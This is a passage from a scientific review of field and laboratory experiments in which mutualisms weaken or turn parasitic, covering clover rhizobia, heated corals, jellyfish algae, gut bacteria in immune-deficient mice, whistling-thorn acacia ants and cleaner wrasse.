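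Most of the ecological effect arose because seedlings were less likely to form any nodules when the main symbiont was rare. This part of the decline is closer to abandonment of the mutualism than to parasitism. The pots may exaggerate it, since each seedling had only the rhizobia in 2 millilitres of diluted soil, while a clover root in a field grows through far more soil and has more time to encounter a symbiont.

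### A smaller benefit or a net harm

The 55 per cent loss comes from comparing plants given different soils, not plants with and without rhizobia, so the bacteria from the fertilized plots may still be mutualists. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that adding more symbionts, even poor ones, might improve clover growth, which would not be true of parasites.

The bacteria were also least likely to do net harm in the greenhouse. The team withheld nitrogen there to reveal the inherited and community changes, so the plants benefited greatly from whatever the rhizobia fixed. In the fertilized plots, clover can take nitrogen from the soil, but it still can't use the carbon it gives to nodules for its own growth. A mediocre strain that helps clover slightly in the greenhouse could therefore be a parasite in those plots.

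Greenhouse work on *Lotus japonicus* shows how this might happen. Researchers fertilized the plants with one of four nitrogen compounds, and each compound reduced or eliminated the net benefit of having nodules. The plants did not reduce their investment in the symbiosis even when it had become harmful to them. To find out whether clover is harmed in the same way, researchers would have to grow it with and without rhizobia at the nitrogen levels of the Michigan plots.

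It is also uncertain whether the lost benefit would return if fertilizing stopped. Jennifer Lau, who worked on both Michigan studies, told the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) Network that only further experiments could show whether rhizobia would become cooperative again. The poor plasmids were still common after 33 years, but fertilizing had continued throughout, so their persistence doesn't show what would happen without it.

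Adding the missing symbiont to the soil might not be enough. If other rhizobia displaced it, they could do so again, and the introduced bacteria might also acquire plasmids from their neighbours that make them worse partners. Models with a tipping point predict that recovery will be delayed. Researchers could test this by ending fertilization on some of the plots and measuring whether the benefit stays low after soil nitrogen has returned to its old level. If it did, and they could rule out a shortage of good bacteria to recolonise the plots, the result would be the first field evidence of delayed recovery.

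## Experiments on hosts that lose control of their microbes: corals and guts

Nitrogen fertilizer makes rhizobia less useful to a legume. Extra nitrogen harms corals differently, because a coral benefits most from its microscopic algae when they are short of nitrogen. Corals and animal guts both contain dense populations of microbes that the host must control. Researchers have weakened that control by heating corals and by breeding mice that lack part of the immune system.

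### How a coral limits its algae

Reef-building corals are animals, related to jellyfish and sea anemones, that keep single-celled algae called dinoflagellates inside their cells. The algae use sunlight to make sugars and pass much of the carbon in them to the coral. In return, the coral's waste supplies the algae with carbon dioxide, phosphate and ammonium, a form of nitrogen. Animal hosts can receive up to 95 per cent of what the algae make, according to work cited in *A shift away from mutualism under food-deprived conditions in an anemone-dinoflagellate association*. Most corals get up to 90 per cent of their energy this way, according to an estimate in *Protein evolution in two co-occurring types of Symbiodinium*.

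An alga needs nitrogen as well as carbon to grow and divide. When nitrogen is scarce, it makes more sugar than it can use and releases the surplus to the coral. When nitrogen is plentiful, it uses the sugar to build new algae. The surplus carbon hypothesis about mycorrhizas follows the same logic, except that the plant, which is the host, has the surplus.

The coral keeps nitrogen scarce partly by taking up ammonium itself and combining it with carbon from the algae to build amino acids. The sugar that the algae supply therefore helps keep them short of nitrogen. The algae also compete with one another for nitrogen, and *Intracellular competition for nitrogen controls dinoflagellate population density in corals* concludes that this competition limits their density in the coral's tissue. None of this requires the coral to tell good algae from bad ones, whereas a legume sanctions particular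 nodules.

Corals lack the enzyme needed to use nitrate, so they can't compete with their algae for it. Rädecker, Pogoreutz and colleagues (2021), in *Heat stress destabilizes symbiotic nutrient cycling in corals*, cite studies in which moderate extra ammonium did no damage to heated corals, while extra nitrate reduced the carbon they received and made them more likely to bleach. Ammonium can even help the host. Sea anemones that shelter clownfish grow faster than those that don't, and Leung and Poulin (2008), in *Parasitism, Commensalism, and Mutualism*, attribute this mostly to ammonium in the fishes' waste, which feeds both the anemone and its algae.

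Bleaching happens when a coral expels or digests its algae and turns pale. Water only 1 to 2 °C above the usual summer maximum can cause it, and a bleached coral may starve. In 2009, Wooldridge proposed that the partnership fails before the coral turns pale. In his model, extra nitrogen lets the algae multiply during the warm weeks before bleaching. The algae then keep more of their carbon, so the coral has to burn its fat reserves. In a field comparison on the Great Barrier Reef, corals near the shore, where nitrogen runs off the land, bleached at temperatures 2 °C lower than corals further out. This fits the model, but inshore and offshore reefs differ in many other ways.

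### Tracing carbon and nitrogen in heated corals

In *Climate change promotes parasitism in a coral symbiosis*, Baker, Freeman and colleagues (2018) tested the model on *Orbicella faveolata*, a Caribbean coral. They took pieces from ten shallow and ten deep colonies in Belize and cut each piece into three fragments. They froze one immediately, kept another at about 26 °C, and warmed the third over eight days to 31 °C, which was not hot enough to bleach it in that time. Starting a day later, they sealed the live fragments in bottles of seawater for almost ten hours.

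The water contained bicarbonate made with carbon-13 and nitrate made with nitrogen-15, heavy isotopes that are rare in nature. Because only the algae can use nitrate, nitrogen-15 in the coral's tissue must have passed through the algae. The table gives the percentage of each element's atoms that were the heavy isotope afterwards.

| Isotope and tissue | Shallow, 26 °C | Shallow, 31 °C | Deep, 26 °C | Deep, 31 °C |
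|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-13 in algae | 2.42 | 2.76 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| Carbon-13 in coral | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| Nitrogen-15 in algae | 0.96 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.74 |
| Nitrogen-15 in coral | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Warming increased the algae's nitrogen uptake by almost a third at both depths, but increased their carbon uptake only in shallow corals, by 14 per cent. The share of algae that were dividing rose from 6.4 to 7.4 per cent. The corals gained no detectable extra carbon or nitrogen.

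The carbon content of the coral's tissue fell by 15 per cent, while that of the algae did not change. Warmed fragments also released 39 per cent less oxygen overall (4.66 milligrams per litre against 7.65). The paper's abstract gives 60 per cent, but that is roughly how much more oxygen the cool corals released. Because the algae were fixing at least as much carbon as before, Baker and colleagues inferred that the warmed corals were respiring faster and using up their reserves.

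Each colony supplied a fragment at each temperature, so differences between colonies can't explain the results. The shallow and deep corals housed different algae. The shallow type is considered opportunistic and the deep type a beneficial partner, but both kept more nitrogen when heated.

Baker and colleagues concluded that the costs to the coral had overtaken the benefits, and that the algae were therefore becoming parasites. Their experiment shows that the exchange got worse for the coral, but not that the coral would have been better off alone. The heated coral received about as much from its algae as before but needed more, and the algae kept everything extra they gained. Warm water speeds up an animal's metabolism whether or not it has algae, so a heated coral without any would have had the same higher needs and no sugar from algae. The experiment included no such corals for comparison.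 Every bottle also contained added nitrate, so the results don't show whether heat would have had the same effect in cleaner water.

Rädecker and colleagues heated their corals for longer and traced the isotopes into single cells, using an instrument that scans thin slices of tissue with an ion beam and maps where each isotope is. They kept fragments of five colonies of *Stylophora pistillata* from the central Red Sea at either 29.1 °C, the yearly average where the corals had lived, or 32.9 °C, the summer maximum. The team measured the exchange on day 10, when the heated corals still looked normal and had as many algae as the controls. After 21 days, the heated corals had visibly bleached and lost 78 per cent of their algae.

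| Measurement on day 10 | Heated corals compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Respiration of coral and algae together | 46% higher |
| Photosynthesis | 27% higher |
| Labelled carbon in algae | 36% higher |
| Labelled carbon in coral tissue | 26% lower |
| Labelled ammonium in algae | 53% lower |
| Labelled nitrate in algae | 81% lower |
| Share of algae dividing | About three times as high |

The algae could have had more nitrogen despite the two falls in labelled nitrogen, because the label was in the seawater and the heated corals had stopped absorbing ammonium from the water and begun to release it. The algae were probably living on unlabelled ammonium from the coral. Gene activity supported this explanation, with the coral building fewer amino acids and breaking down more of them for energy, which produces ammonium.

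Rädecker and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Heat raises the coral's need for energy, so it breaks down amino acids and releases ammonium. The algae use the ammonium to multiply and keep more of their sugar for that growth. This leaves the coral with even less energy, so it breaks down more amino acids. The coral also needs carbon from its algae to lock up ammonium, so its control over ammonium weakens as carbon runs short. *Heat stress reduces the contribution of diazotrophs to coral holobiont nitrogen cycling* reports that heat made bacteria in the coral fix more nitrogen, but neither the coral nor its algae took up the extra, as would be expected if both already had enough.

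As the algae multiply, each gets a smaller share of the nitrogen, which counteracts the loop and may make nitrogen scarce again before the coral starves. Rädecker and colleagues think this can stabilise the partnership under moderate warming but not under rapid or severe warming. The result resembles the tipping point in the evolutionary model described earlier, though here the change takes days and neither partner needs to evolve.

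The fall in labelled carbon in the coral could mean that the coral received less sugar or that it burned more of what it received, because the method detects only carbon built into solid tissue. The team acknowledges that both causes probably contributed. Heated algae took up about a third more nitrate in the Belize experiment but far less in the Red Sea one. The Belize corals had spent only a day at full heat, compared with a week for the Red Sea corals, so they may not yet have begun to release much ammonium, though neither experiment tested this.

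*Destabilization of mutualistic interactions shapes the early heat stress response* (2025) reports an even earlier start to the trouble, with a gradual shift from nitrogen shortage to carbon shortage below one degree heating week (equal to one week at 1 °C above the usual summer maximum). Opportunistic bacteria also began to replace helpful ones. The experiment used only three colonies, so the timing is uncertain.

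### Selfish algae or damaged algae

An older account attributes bleaching to heat damage in the algae rather than to the algae exploiting the coral. Heat damages the machinery they use for photosynthesis, and they leak reactive oxygen species, which harm living cells. The coral's immune system responds by getting rid of the algae. Heated algae do release more of these compounds, and corals given antioxidants bleach less severely.

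Rädecker and colleagues list three objections to treating this as the main cause. Corals can bleach in the dark, when their algae aren't photosynthesizing. Oxidative damage in the coral can appear before the algae's photosynthesis falters. And the amount of superoxide (one of the toxic compounds) outside the cells doesn't correlate with how many algae a heated coral has or whether it has bleached.

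Their own measurements do not fully rule out the older account. On day 10, algae from heated corals released 45 per cent more reactive oxygen than algae from controls, and the corals whose algae released the most also had the most damage. Photosynthetic efficiency had fallen by only 7 per cent. Visible bleaching came about ten days later, so the team doubts that reactive oxygen triggered it directly, but they accept that the damage could have built up until the coral could no longer cope. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and a coral already short of energy because of its algae would probably be less able to repair oxidative damage.

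If hunger is an important part of the problem, feeding the coral should help. In *Heterotrophy promotes the re-establishment of photosynthate translocation in a symbiotic coral*, heated algae again kept a larger fraction of the carbon they fixed, and the coral's skeleton grew more slowly. Fed corals were less affected and restored the normal exchange more readily afterwards. Food also supplies nitrogen, but Rädecker and colleagues note that most of it seems to go into the coral's own tissue.

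Corals respond to heat in different ways. *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation* reports that several species warmed by 4 °C over five days showed no early rise in algal density and no early fall in the carbon they received from their algae. The researchers had fed the corals and added no nitrate, and they suggest that algae may become parasitic only when nutrients are plentiful. If so, nutrient pollution would matter as much as heat. Christian Voolstra, one of Rädecker's co-workers, told his former university, KAUST, that controlling nitrate in the water could help to weaken the harmful feedback loop when reefs warm.

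The exchange of nutrients also depends on the species of alga. *Thermotolerant coral–algal mutualisms maintain high rates of nutrient transfer* compares corals that house the heat-tolerant *Durusdinium trenchii* with corals that house species of *Cladocopium*. Both kinds of algae supplied similar amounts of carbon and nitrogen at normal temperatures, but under heat, corals with *Durusdinium* kept up a high rate of exchange, far above that of corals with *Cladocopium*. The similarity at normal temperatures is surprising because, according to research cited in *Competitive traits of coral symbionts may alter the structure and function*, corals at those temperatures usually get more carbon and nitrogen from a heat-sensitive species than from *D. trenchii*, and grow faster with it. Where that holds, the better partner depends on the temperature, and a coral that switches to *D. trenchii* may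 give up some growth for protection against heat.

The results may not apply even to other populations of the same species. *Stylophora pistillata* bleached at 32.9 °C in the central Red Sea experiment, but *Common reef-building coral in the Northern Red Sea resistant to elevated temperature* reports that the species tolerates warming further north.

Sea fans and their relatives provide some support for Bronstein's prediction that facultative partnerships would vary more than obligate ones. *Symbiotic interactions and climate change implications of the octocoral microbiome* notes that species which depend on specialised algae tend to resist bleaching, while those that bleach more easily include several that feed themselves and can manage without algae. These species also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

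### Changing how jellyfish algae spread

Heating a coral changes its conditions but not the inherited traits of its algae. An experiment on the upside-down jellyfish, *Cassiopea xamachana*, changed the algae's inherited traits instead. The animal starts life as a small polyp attached to the seabed and needs algae to develop into a jellyfish. *Host–symbiont plasticity in the upside-down jellyfish Cassiopea xamachana* reports that a polyp without algae stays a polyp indefinitely but, if fed, buds off copies of itself. Researchers can therefore raise algae-free animals and infect them with whichever algae they choose.

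In nature, the jellyfish mostly acquire their algae from seawater, a route that should favour parasites, yet the algae usually help their hosts. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes two possible reasons. The same partners may stay together long enough for cooperation to benefit them both, or the hosts may reward helpful algae and punish harmful ones.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, controlled how the algae spread. In one treatment, algae could pass only from parent to offspring, and in the other, only between unrelated hosts. The algae that spread between unrelated hosts came to multiply and disperse faster than the others, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. In their review, *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite-mutualist continuum*, Drew, Stevens and King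 cite similar results from a bacterium that lives inside amoebae.

This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the coral experiments provide, because the researchers measured both partners and found that the algae gained while the hosts lost. But the main comparison was between two sets of algae, not between polyps with and without algae, so it is safer to call the algae "less cooperative" than "parasitic".

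The experiment also raises the question of why wild algae, which usually spread between unrelated hosts, didn't become harmful long ago. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm that algae did and the algae's own fitness. This may limit how harmful they become, because algae that weaken their host too much have less to live on.

Harmful algae may also arise within a single jellyfish as it ages. *Experimental Evidence for the Evolution of Cheating in an AlgalInvertebrate Symbiosis*, a conference abstract, describes polyps infected with algae from jellyfish either less than a year old or about five to seven years old. The algae from old jellyfish killed more polyps and slowed the growth of the survivors. The researchers had predicted this because the fastest-multiplying algae have years to displace the others in a long-lived host.

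Hosts can also carry algae without benefiting from them. In *Cnidarian–algal partnerships structure bacterial communities during strobilation in Cassiopea xamachana* (2026), researchers gave algae-free polyps one of four kinds of algae, including a mutant with impaired photosynthesis. Polyps with the mutant failed to become jellyfish, as did polyps with no algae, and both groups carried more opportunistic bacteria. The bacteria could have caused the failure or resulted from it.

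### How a gut controls its residents

Most gut bacteria help their host or do it no harm. A pathobiont is a resident microbe that is normally harmless but causes disease when the host's control weakens. The host controls its gut bacteria in several ways. A layer of mucus keeps most of them away from the gut wall. Antibodies released into the gut stick to bacteria and make it harder for them to reach the wall, and immune cells deal with those that get through. The cells lining the colon also use up oxygen, which limits bacteria that grow faster with oxygen, such as many Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *Escherichia coli*.

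Immune cells can let bacteria invade if they respond too weakly, or injure the gut themselves if they respond too strongly. Much of the damage in an inflamed gut comes from this host response, whereas in a heated coral, the algae take a larger share of what both partners need.

Garrett, Lord and colleagues (2007), in *Communicable ulcerative colitis induced by T-bet deficiency in the innate immune system*, studied mice that lacked T-bet, a protein that switches other genes on and off in immune cells. The mice also had no T cells or B cells, and so no antibodies. According to Harvard Medical School's *immune defect makes gut bacteria turn bad*, all the mice fell ill, with inflamed colons that looked just like human ulcerative colitis.

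Without T-bet, immune cells called dendritic cells produced too much TNF-alpha, a signal that promotes inflammation. *Bacteria without borders*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, explains that the excess killed cells in the bowel lining and left it injured in places. The mix of bacteria also changed. The researchers varied the microbes and the hosts separately to test whether the bacteria were necessary for the disease and whether they could spread it.

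| Mice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No T-bet, T cells or B cells; ordinary gut microbes | Colitis without any other trigger |
| The same, treated with antibiotics | Colitis cleared up |
| The same, raised without microbes | No colitis |
| Normal T-bet; offspring of sick mice or unrelated adults exposed to them | Inflammation, usually mild |

The second and third rows show that lacking the immune regulator T-bet did not cause colitis without bacteria. The mice in the last row had T-bet and still became ill. The bacteria had changed in the sick mice so that a healthy host could not fully control them. *The transcription Factor Tbet regulates instetinal inflammation mediated by IL7 receptor innate* (2012), a follow-up that summarises several of these results, calls the inflammation in mice with T-bet low-grade, so their immune controls evidently still limited the disease.

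The experiment removed more than one of the host's controls on its microbes at once. Mice that lacked T-bet but had an otherwise intact immune system were more susceptible to colitis, but the spontaneous disease appeared in mice that also lacked T and B cells. The controls seem to compensate for one another, so losing one may have little effect until another fails.

At least part of the shift came from a change in the host's mixture of microbial partners, although that change began with a failure in the host. *Enterobacteriaceae act in concert with the gut microbiota to induce spontaneous* (2010) compares the sick mice with mice that also lacked T and B cells but still had T-bet. The two groups had distinct gut communities, and Enterobacteriaceae acted together with the other resident microbes to cause the disease.

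A single bacterial strain can also evolve in a weakened gut. In their review, Drew and colleagues describe an experiment in which a harmless strain of *E. coli* evolved inside young and old mice. In the inflamed guts of the old mice, selection favoured mutations in genes for coping with stress, some of which are linked to disease. Drew and colleagues say this may have moved the bacteria towards causing disease, but a mutation in such a gene doesn't prove that the strain harms its host more.

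Evolution in a gut can also make a microbe more helpful to its host. Drew and colleagues report that when researchers let the bacterium *Enterococcus faecalis* evolve inside nematode worms, it became highly beneficial to them because it produced more reactive oxygen, which suppressed infection by the dangerous *Staphylococcus aureus*. The same kind of compound damages heated corals, but it protected the worms because *S. aureus* was a greater threat to them.

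### Whether the microbe gains

A microbe that harms its host is a parasite only if it gains from the association. The jellyfish algae that spread between unrelated hosts clearly did better than the others in the short run. In the Red Sea experiment on heated corals, the algae had more carbon on day 10 and were dividing about three times as often, while the coral was going hungry. By day 21, most of the algae were gone. If the expelled algae died, both sides lost, despite the algae's early gain.

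Some algae might still benefit overall. Baker and colleagues cite reports that certain kinds survive above 34 °C, even after a coral has expelled them. An alga that multiplied quickly, left a dying coral and infected another would have benefited from the harm, as the jellyfish algae did. Neither heating experiment followed the algae after they left. Algae don't always leave, either. In *Host starvation and in hospite degradation of algal symbionts*, Toullec, Rädecker and colleagues (2024) found that heat-stressed *Cassiopea* starved while their algae broke down inside them.

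The usual account also assumes that the algae benefit from living in a healthy coral, but this is uncertain. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) studied a single-celled host that keeps algae in a similar way. The partnership harmed the host in dim light and benefited it in bright light, but the algae did worse with the host than without it at every light level. The partnership lasted because the host exploited the algae. A coral that starves its algae of nitrogen and takes most of their sugar might also be exploiting them. If so, the early effect of heat would be to free the algae from exploitation rather than to turn a mutualist into a parasite. Testing this would require comparing the algae's reproduction inside corals and in open water, at normal and raised temperatures.

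In the mouse gut, some bacteria probably gained and others lost. Those that became more common in the sick mice could also spread to new hosts. Garrett and colleagues showed that the disease could spread, but not that causing it helped the bacteria to spread. Much of the injury came from excess TNF-alpha, and a host can damage itself in this way whether or not any microbe benefits. To test whether causing disease helps bacteria to spread, researchers could put equal numbers of a disease-causing strain and a harmless relative into the same mice, block the inflammation in half the mice, and count how many of each strain reached new hosts.

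## Field experiments that remove the enemy: ants and acacias

A partner that protects its host should become less useful when the host's enemies disappear. This was true of the treehoppers in Arizona, where ants made no detectable difference to them in the year when spiders were rare. In Kenya, researchers fenced out the large animals that eat an ant-guarded acacia. After ten years, the guard ants on many of the trees had been replaced by a different ant that helps wood-boring beetles attack the tree.

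### The tree and its four ants

The whistling-thorn acacia, *Acacia drepanolobium*, dominates heavy clay soils across much of upland East Africa. Some of its thorns are swollen and hollow, and ants nest inside them. Glands near the bases of the leaves produce nectar, which the ants drink. In return, the ants attack animals that browse on the tree, including elephants and giraffes.

Almost every mature tree houses a single ant colony, though one colony may occupy several trees. At the Kenyan sites, four ant species compete for the trees, and they differ greatly in how well they guard them. The table uses measurements from Palmer, Doak and colleagues (2010), *Synergy of multiple partners, including freeloaders, increases host fitness*, and gives each species an informal name.

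| Ant | Workers responding to a disturbance | Shoots browsed by mammals | Distinctive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard ant (*Crematogaster mimosae*) | 17.6 | 3.3% | Relies heavily on nectar and swollen thorns |
| Pruning ant (*C. nigriceps*) | 15.0 | 2.5% | Destroys flower buds, which sterilises the tree |
| Recluse ant (*Tetraponera penzigi*) | 5.4 | 3.8% | Destroys the nectar glands and seldom leaves the tree |
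| Cavity ant (*C. sjostedti*) | 1.3 | 8.0% | Nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the wood |

Pruning its tree and destroying the nectar glands both help an ant colony keep the tree. A pruned tree is less likely to touch a neighbour from which rivals could invade, and a tree without nectar attracts fewer rivals.

### Ten years without large herbivores

In 1995, researchers fenced off areas of savanna, called exclosures, to keep out every wild herbivore heavier than 15 kilograms. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2005 comparison of trees in six exclosures and six open plots, each covering 4 hectares.

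Trees in the exclosures had fewer swollen thorns and fewer active nectar glands. The sampled trees were an estimated 47 to 70 years old, so individual trees had reduced their rewards when browsing stopped, rather than being replaced by a new generation with different inherited traits. Trees with pruning ants hardly changed, probably because pruning resembles browsing and keeps the tree producing rewards.

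The reduction hurt the guard ants most. They normally occupy about 52 per cent of the trees, compared with 16 per cent for the cavity ants.

| Measurement | Exclosures compared with open plots |
|---|---|
| Trees occupied by guard ants | Over 30% fewer |
| Average size of a guard ant colony | 47% smaller |
| Guard ants' aggressive response to a disturbance | 50% weaker |
| Branches on which guard ants tended sap-sucking insects | 19.4%, against 9.7% |
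| Trees occupied by cavity ants | About twice as many |

Guard ants drink a lot of nectar and raise their young only in swollen thorns, so smaller rewards mean smaller colonies. Ants win trees by attrition, which gives larger colonies an advantage. Cavity ants take little nectar, eat more insects and raise their young in beetle holes, so they lost little when the trees reduced their rewards. Palmer's team also considered whether the fences had helped cavity ants by increasing their insect prey, but found no significant difference in insects and similar animals between fenced and unfenced plots.

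The team used eight years of records from more than 1,750 marked trees to find out how the change of ant affected them. Trees with cavity ants grew more slowly than trees with any of the other three species and died about twice as often. Beetles were a likely reason. Trees from which the researchers removed cavity ants suffered 77 per cent fewer new beetle attacks over 18 months than trees that kept them. Guard ants and pruning ants appeared to protect their trees from beetles.

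### Why losing an enemy could harm the tree

The fences kept out elephants but not beetles. A tree that cuts its rewards to ants when browsing stops therefore loses protection against the beetles. It also can't do without ants, because another colony may take over when the defending colony weakens.

Removing browsers harms a tree overall only if the extra beetle damage exceeds what the tree saves on rewards and browsing. In an invented example, a tree in open savanna uses 10 units of growth on rewards and loses 5 to browsers and 1 to beetles, 16 in total. Inside a fence, it uses only 3 on rewards and loses none to browsers, but cavity ants move in and it loses 15 to beetles, 18 in total. The fence harms this tree because beetle damage rises by 14, while the tree saves only 12. If it lost only 10 to beetles, it would gain from the fence.

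The Kenyan experiment did not measure this total directly, because its records of growth and death compare trees with different ants, not fenced trees with unfenced ones. The paper therefore calls strong harm to the trees "likely". In Mongabay's *Disappearance of elephants, giraffes causes ecological chain reaction* (2008), Palmer went further and said that losing the mammals makes individual trees grow more slowly and die younger. There is good evidence for each step, but a tree with worse ants and no browsers might still be better off overall.

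Two of the routes described at the beginning operated together here. One was a direct change in the same pair of species, as guard ants that kept their trees became weaker defenders and tended more sap-sucking insects. The other was a swap of partners, with cavity ants replacing guard ants on other trees. The guard ants' net effect on a fenced tree looks smaller, but researchers would need to compare the growth of fenced trees with and without guard ants to show that it had become negative.

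Exclosures are valuable because they establish causes in the wild. The researchers randomly chose which plots to fence within each of three blocks of land, so differences in soil or rainfall are unlikely to explain the results. The ants could also fight, spread and abandon trees, which they could hardly do on potted trees.

But all the plots were in one area of Kenya, and the fences excluded every large herbivore at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of elephants from that of giraffes. Ten years is also short for a tree that can live more than a century, and probably covers only a few generations of ant colonies. Palmer's team concluded that large herbivores had driven both the evolution and the maintenance of the mutualism, but the experiment supports the claim about maintenance much better than the one about evolution.

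It is also uncertain whether the mutualism would recover if the fences came down. This acacia's defences can change within a tree's lifetime, unlike some traits that persist after the partner they served is gone. Earlier work in the same exclosures had shown that trees reduced their thorns when they were not browsed, and that researchers could induce the thorns again. The trees would probably restore their rewards too, but the guard ants would still have to retake trees from established cavity ants.

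### Freeloaders over a tree's lifetime

The pruning ant sterilises the tree and the cavity ant exposes it to beetles, so both look like parasites in the short term. Palmer and colleagues asked how each ant affected a tree over its whole life. They used the marked trees to estimate how growth, survival, fruiting and the chance of switching ants depended on a tree's height and current occupant. They then built a model with 176 categories, one for seedlings and the rest for every combination of 35 heights and five states of occupancy (one of four ants, or none).

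The model gives the long-term growth rate of the tree population, which the researchers used as a measure of lifetime fitness. They lacked a field estimate of how many seeds become seedlings, so they chose the value that kept the population steady with all four ant species present. Then they removed one or more ant species from the model and recalculated the growth rate.

Trees did best with all four ant species. Trees with only guard ants did surprisingly poorly, because these ants defend trees well but often abandon them. The best single partner was the recluse ant, a mediocre defender that rarely leaves.

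The pruning ant helped because it usually occupies small trees, for which surviving matters more than fruiting. Suppose that 10 in 100 saplings reach fruiting size with a weak guard and 20 with a pruning ant. If another species then replaces the pruning ant, the trees it guarded leave twice as many offspring, even though they could not fruit while it was there. If it stayed for life, they would leave none. In the model, other species usually replaced the pruning ant. Trees that reached the age of 54 had a 90 per cent chance of having housed at least three of the four species, and their occupants had changed a median of ten times.

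The cavity ant mostly occupies large trees, and those trees fruit more. They may have more energy to spare because they invest less in ants. In a comparison of 14 pairs of large trees, those with guard ants had 36 per cent more swollen thorns and 56 per cent more active nectar glands than those with cavity ants.

Occupation by cavity ants predicted fruiting in later years, but fruiting in one year did not help to predict a takeover. This is evidence against the idea that cavity ants prefer trees that already fruit well. The team also tested the effect on growth experimentally. They wired the branches of neighbouring trees together so that one colony could invade the other's tree, weakening the stronger colony where necessary. They found that replacing the resident ant species changed how fast the branches grew over the next 18 months.

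The finding that trees do best with all four ant species is less secure than the finding that the supposed freeloaders benefit them, because it depends on an assumption about empty trees. The main model assumes that when an ant species is removed, the trees it would have occupied are more likely to stand empty. When the researchers assumed that they were not, some smaller groups of ants gave trees higher fitness than all four did. The researchers consider that assumption less realistic, and guard ants alone were not the best partner under either one.

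Whether the cavity ant counts as a parasite also depends on what it is compared with. The survival formula in the paper's supplement gives a 2-metre tree without ants a 5.7 per cent chance of dying in a given year, compared with 3.7 per cent with cavity ants and 1.7 per cent with recluse ants. The cavity ant is therefore worse for survival than the ants it replaces, but apparently better than no ants. Part of that last difference may arise because ants abandon ailing trees.

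These results make it harder to judge how much the trees inside the exclosures were harmed. A tree taken over by cavity ants faces a higher risk of death but may produce more fruit before it dies. The model's rates came from the marked trees, and none of its simulations reproduced a savanna without large herbivores.

### Losing the guards instead of the browsers

The invasive big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, displaces the acacia's native ants but does not defend the tree. Invaded savanna therefore loses its guards while elephants and other browsers remain, unlike the exclosures, where the guards declined because the browsers had gone. Riginos, Karande and colleagues (2014) reported in a conference abstract, *Disruption of a protective ant-plant mutualism by an invasive ant*, that elephants did more damage to the trees as a result.

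In a preprint, Martin, John and colleagues measured photosynthesis before and after the invasion. After about five years, the carbon fixed by a whole tree had fallen by 69 per cent. The tree's loss is much clearer here than in the exclosures, because no reduction in browsing offsets it.

Besides removing the native defenders, big-headed ants dig among the roots of acacia saplings, which can harm the saplings directly. *Invasive ants dig too greedily and too deep into the roots* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2022) describes a survey of saplings in invaded and uninvaded savanna. Metal cages had protected half of the saplings in each area from large herbivores for nine months. Saplings had markedly smaller crowns in the invaded areas, whether or not they were caged. Comparing invaded and uninvaded land therefore measures the loss of the native ants together with the damage done by the invader. To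 isolate the value of the native ants, researchers would have to remove them without letting big-headed ants in.

The damage to the trees also affects animals that do not interact directly with ants. Kamaru, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Disruption of an ant-plant mutualism shapes interactions*, studied lions and zebras in invaded and uninvaded parts of the savanna. Elephants had thinned the trees in the invaded areas, leaving lions less cover for ambushes. According to Science News' *How an invasive ant changed a lion's dinner menu*, visibility was 2.67 times higher there, and the probability of a zebra kill was 22 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in uninvaded areas.

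A shortage of zebras can't easily explain the difference. In the Rufford Foundation's *Final Evaluation Report* on his project, Kamaru noted that zebras favoured the invaded areas. Lion numbers did not fall either, probably because the lions switched to buffalo, which rose from none of their recorded kills to 42 per cent over the study period. This last step is the least certain, because other things may have changed in the savanna during those years.

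### Weaker guards higher up a mountain

Researchers can also look for a change in the value of ants along a natural gradient. For *Network reorganization and breakdown of an ant–plant protection mutualism with elevation* (2017), Plowman, Hood and colleagues surveyed trees that house ants on Mount Wilhelm in Papua New Guinea, at every 100 metres of elevation from 700 to 1,600 metres. The air cools by about 0.6 °C with each step. The team found 386 occupied trees of 23 species, but none at 1,600 metres.

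To test the ants' defences, researchers pinned a live termite to a leaf of the most common ant-housing tree, *Myristica subalulata*, and a scrap of paper to another leaf as a control. They watched for ten minutes, using ten trees at each elevation up to 1,400 metres. Ants at higher elevations took no longer to find the termite, but they spent less time attacking it and recruited fewer nestmates. Leaves there also had more herbivore damage.

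Individual ant species did not defend their trees noticeably less in the cold. The decline came mainly from a change in which species lived in the trees, as it did for many of the fenced acacias. But unlike the fencing, the elevation gradient was not a controlled experiment. Temperature, insects and forest all change together up a mountain, and Plowman and colleagues studied only one mountain, with a single strip of forest at each elevation.

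They also did not remove ants from any trees for comparison, so they could show weaker protection but not net harm. Net harm is possible because the ants often keep sap-sucking insects inside the hollow stems, and a tree high on the mountain may go on feeding those insects while getting little defence. Removing ants from some trees at each elevation and measuring growth as well as leaf damage would show whether the benefit only shrinks or eventually becomes a loss.

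## Behavioural experiments and reef surveys: cleaner fish

Many reef fish can leave a cleaner that serves them badly, whereas an acacia can't leave its ants. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small fish of Indo-Pacific coral reefs that usually stays at one spot, called a cleaning station. Other fish, its clients, go there to have parasites picked off their skin. According to figures cited in *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus*, a wrasse inspects an average of 2,297 clients a day and eats 1,218 parasites, or about one for every two inspections. The same client may visit up to 144 times a day.

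### The conflict over mucus

Wrasse also eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, and the client must use energy to replace it. In *Cleaner wrasse prefer client mucus*, Grutter and Bshary (2003) gave wrasse a choice of foods to test whether they eat mucus only when parasites are too scarce to be worth searching for, or because they prefer it. They found that wrasse prefer mucus, so even a client with plenty of parasites needs some way to make wrasse eat those instead.

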